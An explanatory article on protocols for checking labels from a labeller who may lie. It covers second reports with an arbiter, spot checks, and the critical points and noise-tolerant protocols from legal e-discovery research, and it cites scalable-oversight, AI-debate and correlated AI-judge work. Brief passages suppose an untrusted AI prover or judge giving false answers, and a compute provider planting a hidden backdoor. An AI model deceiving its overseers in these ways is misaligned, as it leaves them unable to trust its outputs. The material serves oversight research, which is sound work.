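# Checking a possibly dishonest labeller with two reports and an arbiter

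## The problem of checking labels from a source that may lie

A label is an answer that someone attaches to an item of data, such as "relevant" to an email in a lawsuit or "better" to one of two chatbot replies. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's internal settings until its outputs fit the labels, and evaluation measures how often its outputs match labels it has not seen. Whoever supplies the labels can influence both what the model learns and how well it appears to perform. Researchers in legal document review, cryptography and AI safety have designed protocols for a party that needs labels, cannot produce them in bulk and does not trust the supplier. Most of these protocols obtain a second report on the same items and send the disagreements to a trustworthy but expensive source.

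Even labels that nobody falsified contain enough errors to matter. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, an AI auditor examined the answer keys of 612 exam questions, most of which the tested models had disagreed on or failed. It flagged 136 keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option, and 125 of those flags held up against a second reviewer instructed to defend the published key. Removing those 125 questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it broke one tie. Wrong keys in ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam benchmark, limit the achievable score to about 96%, according to *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred AI model. Accidental errors like these tend to affect all models about equally, but someone who wanted a particular model to win could have put the same 125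 errors in questions that its rival answers correctly.

Training labels come from people and, more and more, from other models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising that rate to attorneys who will teach and grade AI systems. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people, and found that some had been fired for letting AI do the rating. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, describe an increasingly common arrangement in which one model judges which of two responses is better, and its choice is used to train another model.

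The checker is often weaker than the labeller. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs one bit per law, indicating whether the company violated it. To confirm a single bit, a human expert would have to read the records too, which is far too much work for one training label. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) stressed that human oversight is scarce, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) stressed that the supervised systems may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The same paper found no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

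### What "dishonest" means

In this literature, a dishonest labeller is one whose reports may differ from the ground truth (the correct labels, whatever anyone reports) on any items and in any pattern. The labeller may know the protocol and put false labels exactly where they do the most damage. The definition doesn't depend on motive. One of Cox's contractors wanted "a little boost" with dull work, and another wanted to sabotage the training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast for rented computers, between a lazy provider that trains a model for less time than it charges for and a malicious one that plants a hidden backdoor. A guarantee that holds for every pattern of false labels covers all of these cases, as well as honest mistakes.

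*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even the best human reviewers make mistakes, so a protocol that rejects a whole report over one false label will also reject honest reports.

### Parties and terms

Document review in a lawsuit illustrates most of the roles. The plaintiff demands all relevant emails. The defendant holds the emails and is the *labeller*, because its lawyers mark which ones are relevant. The *verifier* runs the protocol, compares reports and accepts or rejects. In *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022), the verifier is a neutral third party, perhaps the email provider, that receives all the emails and both sides' labels. It can compute but cannot judge relevance. The plaintiff's lawyers, who label some of the same emails, are the *second reporter*. A *dispute*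 is an email that the two sides label differently, and *escalation* means sending it to the *arbiter*, a trusted but costly source that settles it. Here the arbiter is the court.

In cryptography, a *prover* is a powerful, untrusted party that tries to convince a verifier of a claim. An AI model that has drafted a long contract and asserts that every passage is correct would be a prover. An *oracle* is a source that answers single questions, and the protocol does not use any knowledge of how it works. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat human judgement as an oracle in *How to Avoid Debate*. For example, the oracle could be a lawyer who says whether one passage of that contract is right.

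Two properties describe how well a verifier works. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's true claim with high probability. *Soundness* means that it accepts a false claim with only small probability, whatever the dishonest party does. In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, an honest prover always succeeds and a cheating one succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Running the protocol ten times independently, and rejecting if any run fails, lowers that limit to about 1 in 59,000. An honest prover still always succeeds, but the process takes longer.

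In learning theory, a *hypothesis class* is the set of labelling rules that the verifier regards as possible, such as all rules of the form "pass everyone who scores at least *t*". Data are *realizable* if some rule in the class labels every item correctly. For example, exam results are realizable if everyone who scored 60 or more passed and everyone below 60 failed. If one student with 80 had failed, the results would not be realizable, because no cut-off would fit them all.

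Other fields use different names for the parties. Arun and colleagues have several "trainers" run the same job and a "referee" settle any difference in their outputs. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a learner who must choose between two models of how proteins interact, with help from two competing provers. Finding the truth about one case requires a laboratory experiment. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a "solver" that answers questions alongside an "auditor" that decides whether to challenge the answer. If the auditor challenges it, a judge or a debate gives the verdict.

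| Setting | Labeller | Second reporter | Verifier | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review (*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*) | Alice, the defendant | Bob, the plaintiff | Trent, the third party | the court |
| Outsourced computation (Arun and colleagues) | a trainer | another trainer | the referee | the referee |
| Choice between two models (Canetti and colleagues) | a prover | the competing prover | the learner | the learner, by querying the truth |
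| AI debate | a debater | the opposing debater | the judge | the judge |
| Solver and auditor (Agarwal and colleagues) | the solver | the auditor | the principal, who sets the rewards | a judge or a debate |

The referee, the learner and the debate judge each act as both verifier and arbiter. A weak party can do both only if the question it must finally decide is small. The referee, who may be the client, could never repeat a whole training run but can repeat one operation from it. A smaller question would not help Trent, because he cannot tell a relevant email from an irrelevant one, however few he has to look at.

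### Two reports and an arbiter

The simplest protocol runs as follows.

1. The labeller reports a label for every item.
2. The second reporter labels the same items without seeing the first report.
3. The verifier compares the reports and accepts every label on which they agree.
4. The verifier escalates each dispute and adopts the arbiter's ruling.

If at least one of the two reports is right on every item, and the arbiter is always right, then every final label is correct. This is because two reports that agree must both be right, and the arbiter decides the items on which they differ. Neither party has to be honest on every item, and the verifier never needs to know which one lied.

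Something close to this method is ordinary practice. To check *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models decide in character, three experts answered 176 of its questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the key's answer on 157. A fourth expert reviewed the other 19 (10.8%) and upheld the key every time.

The guarantee fails when both reports are wrong in the same way, because nobody then raises a dispute. Arun and colleagues state that if all the trainers are dishonest, the referee still exposes all but one of them and accepts a wrong output from the last. Two reporters may give the same wrong answer because they colluded, or simply because they tend to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading AI models from different companies as judges. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same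 mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose two reporters are each wrong on a share *p* = 8% of yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on *p*² = 0.64% of items, or 64 in 10,000. If their errors have correlation ρ, the share is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), which for ρ = 0.56 is about 4.8%, or 476 in 10,000. Comparing their reports then catches only two fifths of the first reporter's errors. Confidence doesn't help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 96.0% of the verdicts from other AI judges repeated the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier-like judging model, against 50.3% under independence. A second reporter of a different kind does better. In the data of Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small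 models were much less accurate, so they would raise many more disputes.

Settling disputes can be expensive. If 10.8% of 10,000 items went to a lawyer at $400 an hour, and each took ten minutes (a guess, and probably a low one for legal work), the bill would be about $72,000. That assumes both reporters are trying to label correctly. A dishonest reporter can contest every item and push the bill past $650,000, about what it would cost to have the arbiter label everything. Canetti and colleagues describe a shortcut for when one of the two reporters is known to be honest. The verifier settles a single disputed value, then believes whichever reporter was right about it on everything else. But the honest reporter must never make mistakes, because an innocent error on the chosen item would lead the verifier to accept all of the liar's labels.

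The simple protocol also assumes that the arbiter is accurate. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent model errors on physics problems into genuine errors, correct answers that the grader failed to recognise in an unfamiliar form, and cases where the reference solution was defective. Experts wrote the questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced knowledge, but it still needed a corrected edition, *HLE-Verified* (2026). That paper cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. An arbiter who errs on 5% of 1,080 disputes puts 54 false labels into the final set, and the error rate may be higher because disputed items are likely to be the hard ones.

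### Why random checks miss rare lies

A simpler plan uses no second reporter. After the labeller has committed to its labels, the verifier picks some items at random and has the arbiter label them. This spot check works well against widespread lying.

Checking a random sample is unreliable when lies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 labels are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, each false label has a 0.97 probability of going unchecked. The probability that all ten go unchecked is about 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, so the verifier finds at least one only about 26% of the time. (The exact calculation, without replacement, gives the same result to the nearest percent.) In the terms above, completeness is perfect and the soundness error is 74%. With 100 false labels, the same 300 checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. To reach 95% with ten false labels, the verifier would have to check roughly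 2,600 items, about a quarter of the set, and would still find only two or three of the ten on average.

As a rule of thumb, which Guan and colleagues use in their own construction, about 1/ε random checks give a good chance of catching a labeller who has falsified more than a share ε of the answers. Canetti and colleagues prove a matching limit, so using random examples more cleverly does not get around this. They show that a learner who sees the truth only through randomly drawn examples needs at least 1/η of them to guarantee an error within η of the best available, even with two competing provers to help.

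Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. Chen and colleagues study computations they call robust, where the output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, as with a majority vote over thousands of opinions. Spot checks suffice there, because a liar has to falsify many answers to alter the result. In document review, a few false labels can ruin the result. If only ten of 10,000 emails are relevant and the defendant marks all ten irrelevant, then 99.9% of the labels are correct, but the recall, the share of relevant emails that the plaintiff receives, is zero. A full second report would expose the lie, but it would also show the defendant's entire mailbox to its opponent. The verifier therefore has to choose which emails to check based on what a false label on each could conceal. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan do this by singling out critical points,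 which are emails reported irrelevant that could still be relevant under some allowed rule, even if all the other labels are right.

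## The critical points protocol: which labels must be checked

The critical points protocol lets a plaintiff verify that he has received every relevant email in a defendant's mailbox while seeing as few irrelevant ones as possible. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan set it out in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*. Alice is the defendant, Bob is the plaintiff, and Trent is a neutral third party. The court settles disputes.

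Simpler arrangements fail. Bob could write a program that picks out relevant emails and give it to Trent, but he would need examples to write it, and Alice has them all. Bhandari and Shan (2025), in *Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure*, add that Bob could supply a program designed to extract Alice's secrets. The court could read the whole mailbox, but that would be slow and expensive and would still expose the irrelevant emails.

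Two numbers measure how well a protocol does. Recall is the share of relevant emails that reach Bob, and disclosure is the number of irrelevant emails he sees. Bhandari and Shan calculate recall for the worst report Alice could make, assuming Bob labels faithfully, and disclosure for the worst Bob could do, assuming Alice labels correctly. Handing Bob the whole mailbox gives a recall of 1 and the largest possible disclosure. Trusting Alice's selection gives a disclosure of 0, but recall may also be 0.

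### The procedure

Trent needs to know in advance which labelling rules are possible. This set of rules is called the hypothesis class, and in the 2022 version it contains all linear rules. Software turns each email into a list of numbers, which is treated as a point in space. A linear rule draws a flat boundary through the space, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, and labels everything on one side relevant. The protocol assumes that some linear rule labels every email correctly.

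1. Alice gives Trent all her emails.
2. Alice tells Trent which of them are relevant. Trent treats the rest as reported irrelevant.
3. Trent checks whether any linear rule fits this report. If none does, he sends Bob the whole mailbox and stops.
4. Trent finds the critical points. For each email that Alice reported irrelevant, he switches that one label to relevant, keeps all her other labels, and looks for a linear rule that fits. If he finds one, the email is critical.
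5. Trent sends Bob the emails that Alice reported relevant, together with the critical points.
6. Bob labels these emails, and the court settles any dispute.
7. Trent sends Bob every other email that could still be relevant, given the settled labels.

The last step uses what Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan call the leak operator. Let *A*₊ be the emails settled as relevant and *A*₋ those settled as irrelevant. Leak(*A*₊, *A*₋) contains *A*₋, plus every email that is relevant under at least one linear rule that fits all the settled labels. This step alone guarantees a recall of 1, because the true rule fits the settled labels and so every truly relevant email is in the leak. Checking the critical points keeps the leak small, because each email Bob confirms as irrelevant rules out some of the boundaries that would let other emails leak.

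### An example with ten emails

Suppose a program has given ten emails the scores 1 to 10, one each, and everyone accepts that the relevant emails are exactly those scoring at or above some unknown cut-off. The relevant emails are in fact those scored 8, 9 and 10.

If Alice reports honestly, email 7 is critical, because a cut-off of 7 would fit all her other labels. Email 6 is not critical, because no cut-off makes 6 relevant and 7 irrelevant, and the same is true of emails 1 to 5. Bob therefore receives emails 7 to 10 and agrees that 7 is irrelevant. Emails 1 to 6 must then be irrelevant too, so nothing more is disclosed. Recall and disclosure are both 1.

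Now suppose Alice hides email 8 and reports only 9 and 10. Email 8 is then the critical point. Bob labels it relevant and the court agrees with him. Trent now has three emails settled as relevant and none settled as irrelevant, so any cut-off from 1 to 8 is still possible and the whole mailbox leaks. Alice has failed to hide the email, and she has disclosed seven irrelevant ones instead of one. Other lies turn out no better for her:

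| Alice reports as relevant | What Trent finds | Bob ends up with | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 (the truth) | 7 is critical | 7 to 10 | 1 |
| 9, 10 | 8 is critical | all ten | 7 |
| 8, 9 | no cut-off fits | all ten | 7 |
| none | 10 is critical | all ten | 7 |

The last row is a small version of the earlier case in which 300 random checks usually missed the lie. If a cut-off on a known score separates the emails, Trent can catch the lie every time by sending Bob only the highest-scoring email. Checking a cut-off also takes fewer labels than finding it. Bhandari and Shan note that a learner who can choose which emails to have labelled needs a number of labels that grows with the logarithm of the mailbox's size (about 14 for 10,000 emails), while a verifier needs one.

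### Why the critical points are enough

With linear rules in many dimensions, there may be many critical points, but checking them still settles everything else. Suppose Alice's report fits one boundary, the truth fits another, and she has hidden at least one relevant email. We can gradually turn her boundary into the true one by taking weighted averages of the two scoring formulas. The relevant emails she admitted are on the relevant side of both boundaries, so they stay there throughout. Emails that are irrelevant under both likewise stay on the irrelevant side. Only the hidden emails change sides, and they each do so once.

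Stop just after the first of them has crossed. The boundary now fits all of Alice's labels except that one, so the email is a critical point. It is also truly relevant. Bob therefore always receives at least one hidden email, if there are any. (Should two emails be about to cross at the same moment, a tiny tilt of the true boundary separates them, unless they are at exactly the same point.)

The 2022 paper's proof is geometric. The reported negatives lie inside a region with flat sides, and the critical points are its corners. Any flat cut that removes part of the region also removes a corner, so once Bob confirms that every corner is irrelevant, no allowed boundary can make any point inside relevant.

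The paper also proves that no protocol with perfect recall can show Bob less. Suppose a protocol left out one critical email. Some linear rule makes that email relevant and changes no other label, so Bob would see the same thing whether or not the email was relevant. If it was relevant, he would miss it.

### The 2025 version, for any set of rules

Few real classification problems have a flat boundary. Bhandari and Shan extend the protocol to any hypothesis class, provided that Trent has an oracle that can tell him whether some rule in the class fits a given set of labels. He finds the critical points like this:

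1. He puts all the reported negatives on a list, *M*.
2. He takes one of them, *x*, and supposes that *x* is relevant, that everything Alice reported relevant is relevant, and that all the other emails still on *M* are irrelevant.
3. He asks the oracle whether any allowed rule fits these labels.
4. If no rule fits, he deletes *x* from *M*. Otherwise *x* stays.
5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 until he has tested every reported negative once. The emails left on *M* are the critical points.

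Trent sends Bob these emails and the ones Alice reported as relevant. The court settles disputes as before, but there is no leak step. If the court overrules Alice on even one label, Trent sends Bob the entire mailbox.

The change from 2022 is the deletion in step 4. Once Trent has deleted an email, later tests no longer require it to be irrelevant. This matters when every allowed rule gives two emails the same label. If we add an eleventh email to the example, so that two irrelevant emails, 7a and 7b, both score 7, no cut-off can separate them. Under the 2022 definition neither is critical, because making 7a relevant contradicts the label of 7b, and vice versa. Email 6 is not critical either, so the list is empty. Under the 2025 procedure Trent tests 7a and deletes it, because 7b is still on the list as irrelevant. When he then tests 7b, nothing contradicts making it relevant any more, so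 it stays. Bob sees 7b, and its label also determines the label of 7a.

Bhandari and Shan conclude that the 2022 critical points cannot distinguish an honest report from one that hides both emails. The original leak step would still protect Bob in this example, but it would harm Alice, because with no confirmed irrelevant email Trent would have to release the whole mailbox even if she had reported honestly. The problem does not affect the 2022 proofs because they cover only linear rules and treat the emails as a set of distinct points. Under those conditions, both versions pick the same critical points.

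To prove that recall is 1, we need only consider relevant emails that Alice hid, because Bob sees every email she reported relevant and finds any false label among them. Let *h* be the true rule. Suppose that Alice has hidden some relevant emails and that Trent deletes all of them from *M*. Let *x* be the last one he deletes. By then all the other hidden emails are gone, so everything else on *M* is irrelevant. The labels that Trent gives the oracle in this test are therefore all true, and *h* fits them. The oracle then answers yes and *x* stays on the list, which is a contradiction. So at least one hidden email always remains among the critical points. Bob labels it relevant, the court agrees, and Trent releases the mailbox.

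### How many irrelevant emails Bob sees

Which labels must be checked depends on the hypothesis class. Bhandari and Shan define the class's *Leave-One-Out dimension*, *k*, as the size of the largest set of emails such that, for each email in the set, some rule in the class labels it relevant and all the others in the set irrelevant. For cut-offs on a score, *k* = 1, because a rule that labels the lower-scoring of two emails relevant also labels the higher-scoring one relevant. If the relevant emails could also be those below the cut-off, *k* = 2, because only the highest- or lowest-scoring email in a set could then be the sole relevant one.

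If Alice reports honestly, Bob sees at most *k* irrelevant emails. Each critical point was kept after its test because some rule made it relevant and everything else on *M* irrelevant. All the final critical points were on *M* during each of these tests, so they form a set that meets the definition, and no such set has more than *k* members.

No protocol with perfect recall can do much better for every mailbox. Take a set of *k* emails in which each can be the only relevant one, remove one email, and let Alice's mailbox consist of the other *k* − 1, all irrelevant. If Bob doesn't see one of them, that email could be relevant without changing anything he has seen, so he must see all *k* − 1. This lower bound applies to the worst mailbox for a given class, and an ordinary one may need far fewer checks.

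If the rules are linear with no further restrictions, Bob sees every email in the worst case. For example, if all the emails are irrelevant and lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so all of them are critical. When there are as many dimensions as emails, a linear rule can usually produce any pattern of labels, and then every reported negative is critical.

Dong and colleagues measured a less extreme case. They generated up to 30,000 points in 100 dimensions, with about one positive for every 20 negatives, and shifted the misclassified points so that a linear rule fitted perfectly. About 7% of the negatives were critical. At that rate, Bob would see 2,100 emails from a mailbox with 30,000 irrelevant ones. They couldn't run the same test on real legal documents, which had hundreds of thousands of dimensions, because it required too much computation. The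 2022 method solves a separate optimisation problem for each document, in time proportional to *n*²*d* for *n* documents in *d* dimensions. Their faster method takes time proportional to *ndℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of critical points.

Bob sees far fewer emails if the relevant and irrelevant ones are clearly separated. Bhandari and Shan measure the separation by the *margin*, γ. Draw each email as an arrow from the origin, and add a coordinate if necessary so that the boundary passes through the origin too. The margin is the sine of the smallest angle between any arrow and the boundary. If Trent knows that the true rule has a margin of at least γ, he can leave out all rules with a smaller margin, and *k* falls. When γ is greater than 1/3,

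*k* ≤ (2 + 2γ) / (3γ − 1).

| Margin γ | Smallest angle to the boundary | Irrelevant emails that Bob sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | at most 2 |
| 0.5 | 30° | at most 6 |
| 0.4 | 24° | at most 14 |
| 0.35 | 20° | at most 54 |
| exactly 1/3 | 19° | for some mailboxes, a number proportional to *d* |
| below 1/3 | under 19° | for some mailboxes, a number exponential in *d* |

When the margin is above 1/3, the limit on how many emails Bob reads doesn't depend on the total number of emails or dimensions. With a margin of 0.5 and ten relevant emails, he would read at most 16, whether the mailbox held ten thousand emails or ten million.

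A construction in the appendix of Bhandari and Shan shows why the limit disappears at 1/3. It uses *n* arrows of length 1 that share a common component of length ε and whose remaining components are perpendicular to one another. Each arrow has a rule that reverses the common component and keeps the remaining one. This rule gives its own arrow a score of 1 − 2ε² and every other arrow a score of −ε². Setting ε² = 1/3 makes the scores 1/3 and −1/3, so each of the *n* emails can be the only relevant one with a margin of exactly 1/3. The arrows need *n* + 1 dimensions, so *k* can grow in proportion to *d*. For smaller margins, the remaining components need only be nearly perpendicular, and the number that fit into *d* dimensions grows exponentially with *d*. The resulting lower bound is exp(*c*(1/3 − γ)²*d*) for some constant *c* > 0.

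Bhandari and Shan report no experiments, so it is unclear how often real mailboxes have a margin above 1/3. The number of emails drops from 54 to 6 as the margin rises from 0.35 to 0.5, which gives Alice a reason to exaggerate the margin. If Trent believes an exaggerated margin, he leaves out the true rule, and the proof of recall 1 no longer applies.

### When positives are common

Bob checks the critical points and everything that Alice reports as relevant, so the protocol saves work only when relevant items are rare, as they often are in legal discovery. Dong and colleagues worked with a collection of 723,537 documents, of which 2,154 (0.3%) were relevant to one request and 8,734 (1.2%) to another. Checking all the relevant documents doesn't reduce Alice's privacy, because Bob is entitled to them anyway.

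Positive items are common for many of the labels used to train AI systems. For example, if the label records whether the first of two chatbot replies is better, about half of the items are positive, so the second reporter would have to label at least half of the data.

A verifier who only wants to know whether the labels are right, and doesn't have to deliver the positives, could check fewer items. The argument with the moving boundary works for both kinds of label. If the reported linear rule differs from the true one, the first item to change sides as the boundary moves from the reported rule to the true one has a false label, whether it was reported positive or negative. So it is enough to check the *essential points*, the items whose label could change while all the others stayed the same. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) cites the theorem that, for linear rules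 on lists of yes-or-no features, the essential points alone determine the whole rule. On a two-dimensional grid of any size, three or four points are enough, and the average approaches 3.5 as the grid grows, according to *On the minimal teaching sets of two-dimensional threshold functions* (2013).

### Why Alice should report truthfully

Alice wants to hide relevant emails and keep irrelevant ones private. She cannot hide the relevant ones, because the protocol gives Bob all of them whatever she reports. Her reports can still affect how many irrelevant emails he sees, and reporting honestly keeps that number as low as possible.

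In the 2025 version, the reason is the threat of full disclosure. If she hides even one relevant email, Bob is certain to receive a hidden one, and she loses the privacy of the whole mailbox. Random checks might not catch her.

The 2022 version can disclose fewer emails after a lie, because Trent releases only the emails that the settled labels leave open. But Alice still can't bring disclosure below the number that an honest report would give. An email that is critical under the true labels could be relevant even if Bob knew every other label, so either he sees it when he checks it, or it stays open and Trent releases it.

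This argument assumes that Alice values her privacy. If she doesn't care who reads her irrelevant emails, she has no reason to report truthfully, but she still can't hide anything.

### Training a classifier on the checked labels

Labelling a whole mailbox by hand may be too much work even for Alice. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* therefore also describes how to run the protocol on a sample drawn by Trent. Bob then trains a classifier on the emails he has received, which are the relevant ones and the critical points. Trent checks that the classifier agrees with the settled labels, applies it to the full mailbox, and sends Bob everything it marks relevant.

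If some linear rule fits the whole mailbox, the result is the same as if one honest party had labelled the sample and trained the classifier on all of it. Bob has not seen most of the irrelevant emails in the sample, but the critical points already rule out every boundary that those emails would rule out. The training method must depend only on which linear rules fit the labels. A support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the largest margin, meets this condition, but the perceptron, an older method for finding a linear boundary, does not.

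The guarantee of perfect recall then covers only the sample. For the rest of the mailbox, Bob gets the results an honestly trained classifier would give, including its mistakes.

### What the guarantee depends on

The most demanding assumption is that the true rule belongs to a hypothesis class that Trent knows. Suppose that email 3 in the example is also relevant, because its writer used code words that the scoring program missed. Alice can report only 8, 9 and 10, Bob will confirm that 7 is irrelevant, and nobody will look at email 3. Under the 2022 protocol, honestly reporting 3, 8, 9 and 10 would even hurt her, because no cut-off fits that report and Trent would send Bob everything.

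A larger class is more likely to include the true rule, but it also produces more critical points. If Trent allows every possible pattern of labels, all the reported negatives are critical and Bob reads the whole mailbox. Bhandari and Shan point out that the boundaries language models produce are often complex and may not fit any particular class.

Bob must also want to find the relevant emails. If Alice hides one and Bob also labels it irrelevant, through carelessness or because she has paid him, there is no dispute and the email stays hidden. In a lawsuit his interests make this unlikely, but someone using the protocol to check training data would have to find a second reporter with a similar motive. Bob needs no labelled data of his own. This differs from PAC verification, a method for checking a single prover's claims about a classifier, in which the verifier can draw correctly labelled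 examples.

A plaintiff may contest too many points, though. In the 2025 version, one ruling against Alice gives Bob the whole mailbox, so he has a reason to contest every critical point. If the court were always accurate, his false claims would gain him only delay. But suppose the court wrongly sides with him on 5% of them, independently each time. An honest Alice with six critical points would then have a 26% chance of losing her whole mailbox (1 − 0.95⁶). With 2,100, she would almost certainly lose it. Court errors can also help Alice if she is hiding emails, since a wrong ruling on the only hidden email that Bob received would leave the others hidden.

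Finally, Trent must receive the complete mailbox. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan consider this a weaker demand than the current one, which requires defendants to hand over what is relevant. A lawyer who withholds an email can now claim to have thought it irrelevant, but that excuse wouldn't work if everything had to be handed over. An email provider acting as Trent would already have the messages. The parties could also replace Trent with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique for computing a joint result without revealing the inputs.

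Two years later the same three researchers, working with Shan, called the requirements of their first protocol impractical. Real documents rarely fit a linear rule perfectly, and even honest lawyers mislabel some of them.

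## Label verification when data are noisy and people make mistakes

Under the critical points protocol, even an honest defendant can lose the privacy of her whole mailbox. This can happen in the 2022 version because no allowed rule fits the true labels, and in the 2025 version because of a single labelling mistake. If Alice mislabels 1% of her emails at random and Bob checks 100 of them, he has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake.

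In their 2024 paper, Dong and colleagues propose a Label-Verification protocol for labels that no rule fits perfectly, and a variant that also tolerates mistakes. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee for Bob. It holds with high probability instead of always, allows Alice to hide a few emails, and covers only emails ranked by a single score.

### Sampling below the cut-off

As in the ten-email example, the allowed rules are cut-offs on a score. This time the scores of relevant and irrelevant emails overlap, so even the best cut-off misclassifies some emails.

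1. Alice gives Trent all the emails and her label for each.
2. Trent finds the cut-off that disagrees with the fewest of her labels. The number of disagreements is err(report).
3. Trent sends Bob every email above this cut-off, and every email that Alice reported relevant.
4. Trent ranks the remaining emails from the highest score to the lowest. Alice has reported all of these irrelevant. He sends Bob the *i*-th one with probability min(1, *c*/*i*), where *c* = (2 + 2·err(report)/*k*)·ln(1/δ).
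5. If Bob labels one of these relevant and the court agrees, Trent sends Bob everything. Otherwise Trent accepts Alice's labels for the emails that Bob has not seen.

Trent chooses in advance the probability of failure he will accept, δ, and a tolerance, *k*, of at least 1 (from here on, *k* no longer stands for the Leave-One-Out dimension). A larger *k* means fewer checks but a weaker guarantee about recall.

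Let err(truth) be the number of emails that the best cut-off gets wrong when compared with the true labels. Let *N*₊ and *N*₋ be the numbers of relevant and irrelevant emails. Dong and colleagues prove two things:

- Whatever Alice reports, recall is at least 1 − (err(truth) + *k* − 1)/*N*₊, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If Alice reports truthfully, Bob sees on average at most (2 + 2·err(truth)/*k*)·ln(*N*₋)·ln(1/δ) + err(truth) irrelevant emails.

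For example, a mailbox might hold 900 irrelevant and 100 relevant emails, with 98 of the relevant ones scoring highest and the other two scoring much lower. The best cut-off misses those two, so err(truth) = 2. With *k* = 1 and δ = 0.01, *c* is 6 × 4.605, or about 27.6. Bob therefore sees the first 27 emails below the cut-off for certain, the 100th with probability 28% and the 900th with probability 3%. On average, he sees about 123 irrelevant emails, below the formula's limit of 190. Recall is at least 98% with probability 99%.

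The table shows how these figures change with the noise and the tolerance, for the same numbers of emails and an honest Alice.

| Emails the best cut-off gets wrong | *k* | *c* | Irrelevant emails Bob sees, on average | Limit from the formula | Recall, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.2 | 51 | 63 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 27.6 | 123 | 190 | at least 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 18.4 | 90 | 127 | at least 97% |
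| 2 | 4 | 13.8 | 71 | 96 | at least 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 193.4 | 490 | none (above 900) | at least 80% |

When the data are so noisy that even the best cut-off gets 20 emails wrong, Bob reads more than half of the irrelevant emails, and Alice may still be able to hide a fifth of the relevant ones.

### Why the checks belong near the cut-off

Suppose Alice hides the three lowest-scoring of the 98 relevant emails at the top. Her report now fits a slightly higher cut-off, and the hidden emails are the first three below it, so Bob is certain to see them. If Trent had drawn 123 of the reported negatives at random, he would have had about a 36% chance of including at least one of the three.

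In the general case, Bob checks everything above Alice's cut-off, so any relevant email that stays hidden must lie below it. Each such email is a mistake of the cut-off, judged against the true labels. If the cut-off makes at most err(truth) + *k* − 1 mistakes, Alice can have hidden at most that many relevant emails, and the promised recall follows.

If her cut-off makes more mistakes, it is at least *k* worse than the best one. Such a poor cut-off can seem to fit her report best only if she has relabelled many of the emails between the two cut-offs. Suppose this band contains *a* hidden relevant emails and *b* truly irrelevant ones. Dong and colleagues show that the hidden share, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is at least 1/(2 + 2·err(report)/*k*), which is one in six when err(report) = 2 and *k* = 1. All the emails in the band rank among the first *a* + *b* below her cut-off, so Trent sends each hidden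 one to Bob with probability at least *c*/(*a* + *b*), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. If no hidden email is certain to reach Bob, the expected number that do is at least *ca*/(*a* + *b*) ≥ ln(1/δ), about 4.6. The probability that none reaches him is then at most e^(−4.6), or 1%.

The checks also have to reach far below the cut-off. Suppose Alice reports only the top-scoring email as relevant. The other emails can be divided by rank into groups that double in size: the 2nd, the 3rd and 4th, the 5th to 8th, and so on. If one whole group were also relevant, the best cut-off would lie at the bottom of that group and include every relevant email. A protocol guaranteed to do as well as the best cut-off must therefore check at least one email in every group, or about ten in a mailbox of 1,000. This is the idea behind a lower bound in the 2024 paper, under which disclosure must grow at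 least logarithmically with the number of emails.

The probability *c*/*i* spreads the checks in the same pattern. With *c* = 27.6, after the first 27 emails, Bob can expect about 19 more checks each time the distance from the cut-off doubles. The limit on disclosure therefore rises slowly as the mailbox grows, from 190 with 900 irrelevant emails to 317 with 90,000.

### What a strategic Alice would do

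The recall guarantee holds for any report, but the disclosure limit assumes an honest one. To find out what Alice would actually report, Dong and colleagues assume that she dislikes each irrelevant email Bob sees, and that keeping one relevant email from him is worth *w* of those to her. They require δ to be below 1/3 and *N*₋ to exceed both *wN*₊ and

3·(2 + 2·err(truth)/*k*)·ln(1/δ)·ln(*N*₋) + 3·err(truth).

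Under these conditions, her best report gives a recall of at least 1 − (err(truth) + *k*)/*N*₊. The average disclosure exceeds the earlier limit by at most *w*·(err(truth) + *k*). When *k* = 1, her best report is truthful about every email above the true best cut-off.

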